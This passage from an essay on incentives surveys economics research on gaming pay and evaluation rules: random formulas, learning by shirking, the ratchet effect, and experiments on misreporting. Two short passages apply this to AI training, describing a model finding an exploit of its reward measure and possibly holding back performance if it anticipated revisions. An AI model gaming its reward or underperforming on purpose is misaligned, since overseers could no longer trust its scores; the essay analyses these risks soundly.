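Random pay is unfair because two agents who do exactly the same work can be paid differently. In the example with a harder second task, one can be paid for 6.67 units and the other for 1.67. A principal could instead choose the formula after seeing the results. Ederer and colleagues find that this balances effort better and exposes the agent to less risk, because the more an agent favours one task, the less likely the principal is to choose the formula that pays well for it. Employees might still see this as favouritism, and an employer with this much discretion could easily favour some employees over others.

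Secrecy also deprives honest agents of guidance. The agents in the model know that both tasks matter, but a new employee may not know which parts of a job the employer cares about most, and the reward rule is one of the few ways to find out. Ederer and colleagues cite work by the economist Philippe Jehiel, who showed that a principal can gain by hiding how important particular tasks are, but that the agents then adapt their work less well to the circumstances. This affects employees who want to do the right thing as well as those who would have gamed the rule.

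Random rules are also vulnerable to leaks. An agent who learns the result of the toss in advance will spend all ten hours on the chosen task, and even an unreliable rumour does a lot of damage. If it is right three times in four, the agent in the first example does best by spending nine hours on the rumoured task and one on the other. The rumour may also reach only agents with inside contacts, which adds to the unfairness.

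### Learning what an evaluation misses

An agent can find out how an evaluation works without a leak by neglecting part of the job and seeing whether anybody notices. Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Learning to Game the System*, call this learning by shirking. They also describe a peer-rating system at General Electric that distinguished competent managers from incompetent ones for a few years, until employees learned to arrange good ratings for everyone.

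In their model, a job has two tasks, and the employer wants both done. The employer sees the output and one performance measure. Each measure is more sensitive to one of the tasks, but at first neither side knows which. A worker who does only the sensitive task escapes notice with probability p, while one who does only the other task always fails the measure. The first time workers shirk, they have to guess which task to do, so they succeed with probability p/2. If the attempt succeeds, the employer sees nothing unusual, but the worker learns which task the measure is more sensitive to, and every later attempt succeeds with probability p. With p = 0.8, the chance of getting away with it rises from 40 to 80 per cent.

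The employer can replace the measure at a cost. This makes the worker's discovery worthless, because the new measure may depend on either task. The figures below show how many later attempts the worker can expect to base on the discovery if p = 0.8 and the job ends when the employer catches the worker.

| Chance of replacing the measure after each period | Expected later attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Never replaced | 5.0 |
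| 1 in 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 4 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.8 |
| Always replaced | 0 |

A one-in-four chance of replacing the measure removes more than 60 per cent of the value of the discovery and requires, on average, a quarter as many replacements as changing the measure every time.

Replacing the measure on a fixed date every fourth period would cost the same on average, but the worker could choose when to experiment. A discovery is worth 2.4 later attempts just after a replacement and nothing just before the next one. With random replacement it is always worth 1.9, so no time is better than another for experimenting.

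Li and colleagues prove that the best policy depends on how much the employer and worker value their future relationship. If they value it highly, the worker won't risk the job and the employer never needs to replace the measure. If they value it very little, no policy gets the work done. In between, the employer should replace the measure at random, with the same probability after every period, as long as replacing it is cheap enough.

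Neither side in this model is risk-averse. Random replacement works because it shortens the time that anything the worker finds out stays useful, whereas Ederer and colleagues' coin toss works by making the agent's pay uncertain. Under the best policy the worker never shirks, so the employer replaces measures that nobody has gamed, and waiting for evidence of gaming would mean acting too late.

The advice changes if workers discover the weak spot just by doing honest work, a case Li and colleagues study within a simpler class of contracts. If most learning happens this way, the employer does best by keeping a measure for some time and then replacing it, without leaving the replacement to chance. The employer should do this while the old measure is still worth somewhat more than a fresh start, because a worker who has learned to game it may cause a damaging failure if the employer waits longer.

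Training an AI model is probably closer to this second case. A learning algorithm tries variations and reinforces the ones that score well, so it can find an exploit without planning to. Replacing the measure can't deter this search, but it can limit how long the exploit is rewarded. The new measure must also penalise the old exploit, or further training may not remove it.

Some employers can't replace the measure because the job makes one task matter more to the output than the other, but they can choose whether to tell workers which one. Li and colleagues find that telling workers removes their reason to experiment but makes it harder to motivate them to do the other task. If the relationship is valuable enough to keep uninformed workers honest but not informed ones, the employer should keep the critical task secret. If it is less valuable than that, the employer may have to reveal the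 critical task, immediately or later, and accept that workers will neglect the other.

### When a good result brings a harder target

Workers who have done both tasks lose nothing when the employer replaces the measure. But many revisions penalise good work, because whoever sets the target bases the next one on the last result. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes this practice as almost universal in economic planning. An enterprise that does better now earns a higher reward but faces a more ambitious target next time, so it may hold back. This is the ratchet effect, and it explains why Soviet managers were careful not to exceed the plan by much.

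Planners have a sensible reason for doing this. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) explains that a firm generally knows more than the planner about what it could produce, and the planner can learn from its results. Private companies face the same problem. When a company installs new equipment, nobody yet knows what a reasonable day's output is, and *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* points out that adjusting the standard as evidence comes in is efficient. But workers who expect the adjustment have less reason to work hard now.

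Suppose a worker can make 10 units a month and has a target of 6. The employer pays a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target, and each unit above 6 takes effort that the worker values at 0.4. The job lasts two months. The employer sets the second month's target at the first month's output, and the worker must meet it.

| Worker's plan | Output in month 1 | Target in month 2 | Output in month 2 | Total bonus | Cost of extra effort | Worker's gain |
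| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work fully from the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Hold back in month 1 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Work fully, if the employer promises to keep the target at 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The worker does better by holding back. The employer hoped to get 20 units for a bonus of 4, but gets 16. If each unit is worth 2 to the employer, the employer keeps 28 after bonuses, but would have kept 32 by making a believable promise to leave the target alone. The revision leaves the worker worse off too.

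A smaller increase in the target needn't make the worker hold back. If the employer raises it by less than 60 per cent of the first month's excess, the worker gains more from an extra unit now than they lose later, so they work fully in both months. Delaying the increase can also remove the reason to hold back. If the worker could earn bonuses against the old target for two months before a single month under the new one, holding back wouldn't be worthwhile even if the target rose by the full excess.

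A worker who holds back lowers the proxy, whereas gaming usually means raising it, so an employer who checks only for inflated figures won't find anything wrong. Researchers studying workplaces have documented workers restricting their output since at least 1931.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested the effect in an experiment based on a multi-period model in which workers had information that firms lacked. Without competition in the labour market, they observed substantial ratchet effects. Competition nearly eliminated them, as the model predicted, probably because a firm can't impose much harsher terms on a productive worker who can go elsewhere. Hospitals and schools that answer to a single government can't go elsewhere, so the experiment gives more reason to worry about ratchet effects in public targets than in pay in a competitive labour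 market.

The ratchet effect also requires an agent who looks ahead to the next target. A model's score in training usually doesn't depend on how the developer later revises the reward, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hold back. A model might still hold back if it could anticipate the revision and cared about the consequences.

A principal can keep revising a rule without causing the ratchet effect by basing each revision on something the agent can't influence, such as a coin toss, a fixed date or the results of other workers. The principal then has to ignore the agent's own results, which are often the best evidence of what the agent can do.

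## Laboratory experiments: what people report when the scoring formula is spelled out

People who set reward rules often reveal a rule and change it at the same time. Economists have separated the two effects in the laboratory by paying everyone under the same rule and varying only how much of it they explained. In the main experiment of this kind, participants who saw exactly how their answers affected their pay misreported about twice as often as those who didn't, even though an honest answer gave them the best chance of being paid.

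### A rule that rewards honest answers

Economists often need to know what people believe, such as how likely someone thinks they are to win a contest. To encourage careful answers, they pay people according to a scoring rule, a formula that calculates a reward from the stated probability and the outcome. The older quadratic scoring rule pays more money the closer the stated probability was to the outcome. An honest answer earns the most on average, but a risk-averse person has a reason to shift their answer towards 50 per cent, which pays the same whatever happens.

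Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoided this problem by fixing the size of the prize and letting accuracy affect only the chance of winning it. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then answer honestly, however they feel about risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Participants read the chance that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10. They then stated how likely it was that the red urn had been selected, so the correct answer was the number they had just read. A participant who reported q won $8 with chance 1 − (1 − q)² if the draw selected the red urn and 1 − q² if it selected the blue one.

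| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance if the true chance of red is 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the true chance of red is p, the overall chance of winning is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

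Only the last term depends on the report, so a misreport lowers the chance of winning by the square of the error. An error of 0.1 lowers it by one percentage point, and an error of 0.2 lowers it by four. One percentage point of an $8 prize is worth 8 cents. Each answer also had only a 1 in 15 chance of counting towards pay, so reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 cost about half a cent on average.

### What participants did when they saw the numbers

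Each participant answered this question in ten rounds, with the true chance of red set at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. The rule was the same for everyone, and Danz and colleagues told everyone that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. They varied what else participants learned, with about 60 people in each version:

- **Numbers shown:** participants read how the rule worked, and the screen displayed both chances of winning for any answer they tried. After each round they saw the chance they had earned.
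- **Calculator added:** participants could also enter a belief and see the overall chance of winning for every possible report.
- **Numbers withheld:** participants knew only that there was an $8 prize and that accuracy was the best policy.
- **Gradual feedback:** participants started without the numbers but saw the chance they had earned after each round.
- **Description only:** participants read how the rule worked but never saw any chances of winning.

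Danz and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the stated chance as a false report.

| Version | False reports, all questions | When the true chance was 0.5 | When it was anything else | Of these, moved towards 0.5 | Of these, moved towards the nearer extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers shown | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator added | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
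| Numbers withheld | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Gradual feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Gradual feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

The last two columns are percentages of all answers to questions where the true chance wasn't 0.5. The few remaining false reports were on the opposite side of 0.5 from the true chance.

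When the true chance was one half, seeing the numbers made almost no difference. For other chances, it raised the share of false reports from 20.3 to 52.8 per cent. Some of these reports could have been slips with the on-screen slider. Danz and colleagues report in their online appendices that ignoring errors of up to five percentage points still leaves a gap, with 14.7 per cent false reports without the numbers and 40.6 per cent with them. Half of the participants who did not see the numbers answered correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 15 per cent of those who did.

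Most of the extra errors were towards one half. When participants saw the numbers, 28.3 per cent of reports moved in that direction, compared with 5.8 per cent when they did not. Danz and colleagues also estimated the average size of this shift by treating each report as a weighted average of the true chance and one half. The weight on one half was 22 per cent with the numbers shown and 3 per cent without them.

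The pull was about twice as strong when the true chance was 0.2 or 0.8 as when it was 0.3 or 0.7. This fits the formula, because hedging looks more attractive the more certain someone is. A person who is 99 per cent sure of red and reports 89 per cent lowers their chance of winning by about one percentage point if the urn is red, but raises it from 2 to 21 per cent if the urn is blue.

People made fewer false reports overall with the calculator, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The reduction was clearer for probabilities other than one half, though still borderline (p = 0.056).

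Gradual feedback let Danz and colleagues compare the same people before and after they learned about the payments. False reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. Most of the increase was towards the nearer extreme, so this version is better evidence that learning about the payments causes misreporting than that it pulls answers towards one half. The reports may have moved that way because the feedback covered only the selected urn. If the red urn has an 80 per cent chance, it is usually selected, and participants may have noticed that a higher report would have paid more that time.

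After the first answer in each round, participants drew balls from the urn and updated their estimate, which is much harder. Almost nobody calculated the exact answer, so it is difficult to tell who was misreporting. But when the correct answer was far from both 50 per cent and certainty, 11.6 per cent of reports from people who saw the numbers were exactly 50 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent of reports from those who didn't.

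### Choosing among the bare lotteries

Participants might have been confused by the question rather than by the payments, so Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the payments without the question. Each person chose one of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red and a blue ticket that had the same chances of winning as under the scoring rule. People knew the chance that the red ticket would count, but nobody told them which pair was best.

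When the red ticket had a 20 per cent chance of counting, 50.6 per cent of people chose a pair whose two chances were closer together than in the best pair, and 19.8 per cent moved towards the nearer extreme, so fewer than 30 per cent picked the best pair. With a 30 per cent chance, the figures were 38.3 and 18.5 per cent, so most people again missed the best pair.

Danz and colleagues use these results to define behavioural incentive compatibility, which requires a rule to encourage honesty in practice as well as in theory. They propose two minimum conditions: telling people about the incentives should make their reports more truthful, and most people who choose among the incentives alone should pick the theoretically best option. The binarized rule fails both conditions, and the quadratic rule fails the first. In an online test of the quadratic rule with 60 people in each group, false reports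 rose from 25.6 to 39.2 per cent when participants saw the numerical incentives, particularly when the true chance was not one half.

The same team later reviewed many experiments of both types in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) and concluded that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful answers.

### How disclosure changed the result of a study

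These errors can mislead people who rely on the reports. Danz and colleagues showed this by repeating a 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, who had found that men enter competitions more often than equally able women, partly because men are more confident of winning.

In the repeat, students solved addition problems online, first for 50 cents per correct answer and then in a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per correct answer. They then chose one of the two schemes for another round. At the end, they estimated their chances of having come first, second, third or fourth in the tournament. The binarized rule determined whether these estimates won them a $4 prize, and one group saw the chances of winning that prize for each answer.

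| | Numbers withheld | Numbers shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much less likely women thought they were to come first | 15 points | 4 points |
| How much less likely women were to enter the tournament | 26 points | 36 points |
| The same gap after allowing for confidence | 15 points | 38 points |

All three comparisons are between men and women who performed equally well. The results matched the original study when students didn't see the numbers, but when they did, a researcher would have concluded that men were no more confident than women and that confidence didn't explain who competed. Students answered the confidence question after choosing whether to compete, so seeing the numbers can't have affected their choice.

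Danz and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Men's estimates were further from the middle, so they had further to move toward it when shown the numbers. But the groups had only 74 and 68 students. The two estimates of the confidence gap differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, so chance alone could have produced the difference. A larger study by Recalde and Vesterlund, with 263 participants and the original, simpler question about rank, again found that men were more confident, so the version without the numbers seems to be the accurate one.

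Some published findings may have the same problem, because about 70 per cent of the studies that Danz and colleagues reviewed gave participants numerical information about the rule.

### Is this gaming?

Someone who reports 0.6 when the true chance is 0.8 lowers their own chance of winning from 84 to 80 per cent, so this misreporting is not gaming. Workers who cheat under some pay schemes, by contrast, do so to earn more. Still, some participants may have been pursuing a goal of their own that conflicted with the researcher's, and others may have thought that misreporting improved their chances.

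A participant who hedges wants a similar chance of winning whichever urn is selected. Reporting 0.5 guarantees a 75 per cent chance either way, and a person who dislikes depending on the urn might accept a lower overall chance in return. A participant who misunderstands the payments wants the best overall chance but can't combine the two chances correctly. Moving the report from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 if it is red, which looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely.

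In the survey afterwards, some participants described hedging. One wrote that a 50–50 answer would pay 75 per cent of the time "regardless of which urn was selected". Only 70 per cent of those who saw the numbers said they had always given their most accurate guess, compared with 85 per cent of those who didn't, so some of the misreporting was probably deliberate. Many false reports also remained when participants had the calculator.

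But participants who had the calculator moved towards one half and towards the nearer extreme about equally often, so the lean towards one half disappeared. This suggests that many people had been misjudging the trade-off, because the calculator changed neither the odds nor anyone's reasons for wanting to hedge. The calculator helped people more if they did well on a test of reflective thinking. Another participant wrote that leaving both chances at 75 per cent was "my best chance of making the most money", which is wrong. People's measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

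Danz and colleagues roughly estimate that, of the false reports for chances other than one half, about 38 per cent would have occurred without the numbers, the calculator prevented 25 per cent, and some other feature of the incentives accounts for the remaining 37 per cent. That last share can't all be attributed to hedging, because people can ignore or misread a calculator. Choices between the bare lotteries don't identify the cause either, because a person who hedges and a person who miscalculates may choose the same pair. In a 2020 working paper, Danz and colleagues had attributed the false reports to a biased perception of the incentives, but the published article allows for both that explanation and hedging.

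### Listening to people decide

Having people discuss their answers is another way to tell the explanations apart. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, had pairs of participants agree on each answer in a chat window, and two coders read the transcripts for signs of manipulation. Some pairs answered under the binarized rule with the payments on screen, and others received no details. A third group used a price list, in which people choose row by row between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds.

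Under the binarized rule, 16 of 61 pairs experimented with the payment calculator, and 8 departed at least once from a belief they had stated. There were 8 such departures in 671 answers. Pairs mostly used the calculator when they had no idea of the answer. In earlier slides from the project, Healy and Kagel quote a pair who couldn't guess an average quiz score and settled on 50 because it "gives us the best shot". Healy and Kagel conclude that people are confused or overwhelmed rather than manipulative.

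They also tested a rule that rewards exaggeration. A participant's chance of winning was equal to their report if the event happened, and one minus their report if it didn't, so the best answer was 100 per cent whenever the event's chance was above one half. Nobody told participants this. All the pairs still answered 60 per cent when asked about a jar in which 12 of 20 marbles were red, as did about 90 per cent of people answering alone. For a small prize, most people either didn't look for the exploit or didn't want to use it. I therefore doubt that deliberate hedging explains most of the Pittsburgh result, though it may well explain some of it.

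Healy and Kagel's results also leave it unclear how general the harm from disclosure is. Among people answering alone about the jar, 96.6 per cent were right when they saw the binarized rule's payments, compared with 92.1 per cent without any details. For a coin toss, 84.8 per cent were right with the payments shown and 93.7 per cent without details. Results on harder questions were also mixed. When pairs had to update a probability after one draw, 60 per cent were wrong under the binarized rule and 73 per cent without details. On a question about an average, 46 per cent were wrong under the binarized rule and 18 per cent without details.

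Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen caused the effect of disclosure. Participants answered by clicking on a slider, and the true chance appeared in small print that payment information could easily distract them from. The small print might explain the effect, but the slider alone can't, because participants used it both with and without the payment numbers. Healy and Kagel's easy probability questions are a weak test, however, because the answers were 50 and 60 per cent, which leave little or no room for a pull towards one half. The effect was strongest at 20 and 80 per cent.

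Healy and Kagel then ran an online version with about 100 people in each of five groups and concluded that the results depend on the interface. Their participants were American adults who typed their answers, while those in the original study were students who used a slider. The pictures and instructions also differed. Healy and Kagel ask readers not to say that the original study fails to replicate.

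### Other checks, and what researchers do instead

There is still little independent confirmation. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards one half. This makes an error in the analysis less likely, but it can't show whether new participants would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to test this on 140 people, using questions about the UK National Lottery, but recruited at a conference and had only eight participants.

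Other researchers have asked whether complex payment rules are worth using. Burdea and Woon's *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* compared the binarized rule and another incentive scheme with a flat fee, and found that the flat fee took people the least time. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon's *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* found that the two incentive schemes required significantly more mental effort than asking people without paying for accuracy. These studies compare different rules, so they don't isolate the effect of disclosing the formula, but they suggest that a rule can be too complicated for its incentives to help.

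Withholding the numbers produced the most accurate reports in Pittsburgh, but Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable recommending it, because incentives are supposed to work because people know about them. They suggest asking simpler questions with starker rewards, such as which of two events is more likely, and paying only for a correct answer. Such a question has no middle option to hedge with. Healy and Kagel would explain the payments in the instructions, leave them off the answer screen, and tell people that honesty pays best. The description-only version in Pittsburgh took a similar approach, and its rate of false reports was close to the rate with the numbers withheld.

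Both the description-only version and the version with the numbers withheld relied on participants trusting the researchers' assurance that honest answers paid best. Participants seem to have trusted it, since only one of the 60 people without the numbers asked to see the payment rule afterwards. The assurance was also true, because nobody can profit by gaming the binarized rule. An employer whose pay rule can be gamed couldn't honestly give staff the same assurance.

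## Experiments on pay: how workers respond to different and more complex rules

Nobody in the Pittsburgh experiments could gain by misreporting. Under most pay rules, workers can gain by it and try to hide it, so an employer's own records rarely show how much misreporting there is. To measure it, researchers keep a second record of the work, separate from the one that determines pay. They also choose which workers get which rule, so they can tell what the rule caused. But most workers in these experiments faced a single rule for an hour or an evening, so the results show how people first respond to a rule and are little evidence of what they do after months of practice or several revisions.

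### False claims under targets and prizes

Many companies pay a bonus for reaching a target. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2003 that such bonuses encourage people to lie, and that employers should pay in direct proportion to output instead. Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, tested this on 158 economics and business students at a Canadian university. The students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of letters, and they did this seven times for money. They worked under one of three rules:

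- **Piece rate:** 40 cents for every word.
- **Target:** $3.60 for every round with at least nine words, which is what nine words earned at the piece rate.
- **Tournament:** $3.60 for every round in which the student's total was at or above the 85th percentile for the session.

Another student marked each workbook using a word list and a Scrabble dictionary. The owner then got the workbook back and could overrule the marks. Students wrote their totals on a separate sheet and tore the numbered covers off their workbooks, so false claims seemed untraceable. But a final unpaid round had given each student different letters, which let Cadsby and colleagues match each workbook to its sheet without knowing whose it was.

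| Average per student over seven rounds | Piece rate | Target | Tournament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct words | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Falsely claimed words | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| False claims that overruled a correct marker | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Students who overruled a correct marker at least once | 25% | 46% | 26% |

Students with a target made almost three times as many false claims as the others. It isn't clear that they did more work, since the differences in the number of correct words could easily be due to chance.

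With a target of nine words, a student who had eight could gain $3.60 by claiming one false word, compared with only 40 cents under the piece rate. Someone who feels bad about lying might do it for $3.60 but not for 40 cents. Students did lie more when they had just missed the target. For each word closer to nine, the odds that a student lied to earn the bonus were about four times as high.

Jensen's argument doesn't follow from theory alone, however. A worker with a nine-word target gains nothing by falsely claiming a tenth word, while a piece rate pays for every false word. Cadsby and colleagues show that either rule could produce more lying, depending on how quickly guilt grows with the size of the lie. In the piece-rate group, one student made 38 of the 79 false claims, or 48 per cent. The highest share for any student in the target group was 13 per cent. An employer who replaces targets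 with piece rates might therefore have fewer workers who lie, but a few who lie much more.

Some of the false claims were probably mistakes, such as counting a plural as a separate word. In the target group, about a quarter of the false claims that overruled the marker earned the student nothing. Without these, and counting only rounds in which a student could have gained by lying, the target group still made 0.50 false claims per round, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 in the other groups. The evidence for a difference is then weaker (p = 0.06). Cadsby and colleagues also ran only one session for each rule, so something else about the target session might have contributed to the difference.

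Participants in the experiment faced no audits, but Cadsby and colleagues point out that different pay rules need different audits. An employer who pays a piece rate can check unusually large claims. Under a target, a dishonest worker has no reason to claim much more than the target, so the employer would do better to check a random sample of everyone who claims to have met it.

The tournament led to no more cheating than the piece rate in this study, perhaps because students were reluctant to cheat at other students' expense. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016) found much more cheating when they made people compete in a real job. They hired 81 people through a Chicago job board to phone potential donors to a charity for one shift.

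The workers had to call everyone on a list in order. A third of the people on it had given to the charity recently, and 7.1 per cent of calls to them produced a pledge, compared with 0.6 per cent of calls to the rest, who were strangers. A worker who wanted more pledges could skip the strangers and pretend to have called them. Marking a skipped number "no answer" left it for the next caller, who in the competitive groups was the worker's rival, and Flory and colleagues call this sabotage. Marking it "wrong number" took it off the list, which defeated the charity's aim of finding new donors. The phones recorded every number dialled, so Flory and colleagues could check the marks after the shift.

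One group of workers earned $12 an hour. A second group earned base pay of $8 an hour and competed in pairs, with whoever raised more in pledges earning another $8 an hour. A third group competed for the same prize, but learned on arrival that their base pay would be $16 an hour, more than the advertisement had promised.

| | $12 an hour | $8 an hour plus prize | $16 an hour plus prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
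| Number of workers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Skipped a stranger and reported a call | 50% | 94% | 69% |
| Left a skipped number for the next caller | 31% | 63% | 47% |
| Took a skipped number off the list | 31% | 69% | 50% |

The prize nearly doubled the share of workers who lied about calls, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006). The evidence that it increased sabotage in particular is weaker (p = 0.077). The percentages count everyone who did something at least once in about 80 calls, so a worker who skipped one stranger counts the same as one who skipped twenty.

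Half of the workers on the flat wage also reported calls they hadn't made, although they gained no money by it. They may have disliked phoning strangers or ticked the wrong box. Flory and colleagues had expected almost no misreporting in this group. If they had not measured it, they would have attributed about twice as much misreporting to the prize as it caused.

The workers didn't take every opportunity to cheat. They could have harmed a rival far more by crossing off past donors they hadn't had time to phone, but they did this for only 0.6 per cent of the 3,301 past donors' numbers that went undialled. They also showed no clear sign of inventing pledges, even though the prize depended on pledges they reported themselves. On average, 1.1 pledges per worker did not lead to a donation under the flat wage, compared with 1.6 and 1.7 in the two competitive groups. With so few workers, a modest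 number of invented pledges would be hard to detect.

The raise seems to have reduced cheating, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.052). It may also have improved the work. In the group with both the raise and the prize, 53 per cent of workers brought in at least one donation, against 12.5 per cent (two of 16) on the flat wage. With so few workers, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The prize without the raise had no clear effect on donations.

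An employer who copied this would pay each worker $20 more per two-and-a-half-hour shift. If the raise came every month, workers would start to expect it, and a one-evening experiment can't show whether they would still behave better.

### When gaming takes time away from work

Falsifying documents or winning over a manager can take hours away from useful work, whereas writing down a false word takes no time. In *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2019) built a laboratory workplace to measure this loss. They divided 224 students at an American university into groups of four. The students spent two ten-minute periods adding up tables of 36 numbers in their heads, and could browse the internet whenever they liked. Each correct table added 40 cents to the group's production, and each wrong answer took off 20 cents.

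In half the groups, students also had a "boost" button. Pressing it raised a student's recorded performance by 40 cents but produced nothing and froze the student's screen for 30 seconds. Students could use it about once a minute. Some groups shared their production equally, while the others shared it in proportion to recorded performance, including boosts.

Performance pay makes the button tempting, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of four workers can complete ten tables in ten minutes. A worker who boosts four times loses two minutes and completes only eight.

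| What happens | Group production | Pay of a worker who boosts | Pay of a worker who doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody boosts | $16.00 | – | $4.00 |
| One worker boosts, performance pay | $15.20 | $4.34 | $3.62 |
| All four boost, performance pay | $12.80 | $3.20 | – |
| One worker boosts, equal pay | $15.20 | $3.80 | $3.80 |

With performance pay, a worker gains 34 cents by being the only one to boost. When all four boost, they cancel each other out and each earns 80 cents less than if nobody had. If only one of them then stopped, that worker would earn even less, $2.96. With equal pay, even the first worker to boost loses money.

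With performance pay, 93 per cent of the students used the button in a given period, and on average they exaggerated their production by 171 per cent. With equal pay, 33 per cent used it, perhaps out of curiosity, and they exaggerated by 16 per cent on average.

When workers could use the button to manipulate the measure, groups with equal pay produced 28.7 per cent more than groups with performance pay. Without the button, groups with performance pay produced more.

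Frozen screens explain only part of the loss. They took up 13.8 per cent of students' time with performance pay and 2.0 per cent with equal pay, a difference of about 12 percentage points. But production was about 22 per cent lower with performance pay, so the students must also have got less done while their screens were working. A likely reason is that other people's boosts reduced what each table was worth to the student who completed it.

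The result may not carry over to large organisations. In a group of four, a worker paid an equal share of the group's output still keeps a quarter of whatever they produce. In a company of a thousand people, the share would be 0.1 per cent, which gives hardly any reason to work harder.

In a second experiment, Corgnet and colleagues put groups of three workers under a manager, who received 40 per cent of production. In some groups the manager also decided how to divide the rest. Managers could watch recorded performance, so a very productive worker might look suspicious. Workers boosted less than in the first experiment, and those who boosted mostly exaggerated by the smallest possible amount, which was harder to notice. These small exaggerations raised their pay, while larger ones lowered it. Managers also made pay depend less on recorded performance when the button was available. Even so,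 groups whose managers set pay produced significantly less when workers had the button than when they didn't.

### Quantity at the expense of quality

Workers can game a rule without lying, by doing more of whatever the employer counts and doing it less carefully, as the multitask model predicts. *Missing the forest for the trees* (Dadon and Zultan, 2023) describes a field experiment by Hong and colleagues (2018) in which factory workers started to earn a piece rate for output above a threshold. Output rose and quality fell.

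Dadon and Zultan tested whether this also happens when no formula rewards quantity, but quantity partly shapes the manager's impression of a worker. They paired 166 students at Ben-Gurion University as managers and workers. In each one-minute round, the worker added up sets of three two-digit numbers, and every correct answer earned the manager money. The manager then saw a score and chose a bonus for the worker.

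Half the time, the score was the true number of correct answers. Otherwise it was a random number. In one version of the experiment, this number could be as high as the total number of answers the worker had submitted, right or wrong, so workers could raise their average score by typing in nonsense. In the other version, the limit was always seven.

When quantity affected the score, workers submitted about 9.4 answers per round instead of 6.3, but the number of correct answers, which the manager wanted, fell from 4.6 to 4.2.

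By a rough calculation, submitting nonsense raised the expected score slightly faster than honest work did. Each extra nonsense answer added 0.25 and typically took about two seconds, while a correct answer added 0.75 but took about seven. A worker who cared only about the score would therefore have submitted nothing but nonsense. Rounds with no correct answers became more common, so some workers do seem to have given up on the sums, but most did not. Managers paid slightly less for scores above seven in this version, probably because they suspected that such scores were random, and this limited what a worker could gain.

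Workers also became worse at choosing which sums to skip. Skipping the hardest ones leaves more time for easier ones. The skipped sums were clearly harder than the solved ones when quantity didn't count, but the difference was much smaller when it did.

Unlike the students and call-centre workers, these workers all experienced a change in the scoring rule. They worked for ten rounds under one version, then ten under the other with a different manager. Removing quantity from the score raised the number of correct answers by about 0.56 per round. Adding it lowered the number by only 0.13, which could be due to chance. Workers were most productive after switching from the gameable score to the other one. Dadon and Zultan suggest that they were making up for losing an easy way to impress the manager.

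If this is right, people's response to a rule depends partly on the rule they had before, so an employer couldn't predict the effect of removing a measure by reversing the effect of adding it. But the difference between 0.56 and 0.13 isn't statistically significant, so the order may not matter.

Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether paying for quantity lowers quality. They hired people for short jobs in a series of laboratory and field experiments, and found that a piece rate could improve quality when workers were unsure how well the employer could check their work.

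This makes sense if workers learn about the employer from the pay rule. An employer who can't recognise bad work would be foolish to pay by the piece, so workers offered a piece rate may conclude that someone will check their work. The piece rate then gives them a reason to work carefully as well as quickly.

Employers who rely on this take a risk, though. In the General Electric case, employees took a few years to learn how to manipulate the company's ratings. If workers on a piece rate found out after a month that nobody was checking quality, they would still have a reason to hurry but none to take care. Short jobs give workers little time to find this out, so they may make piece rates look better than longer jobs would.

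### Rules too complicated to game

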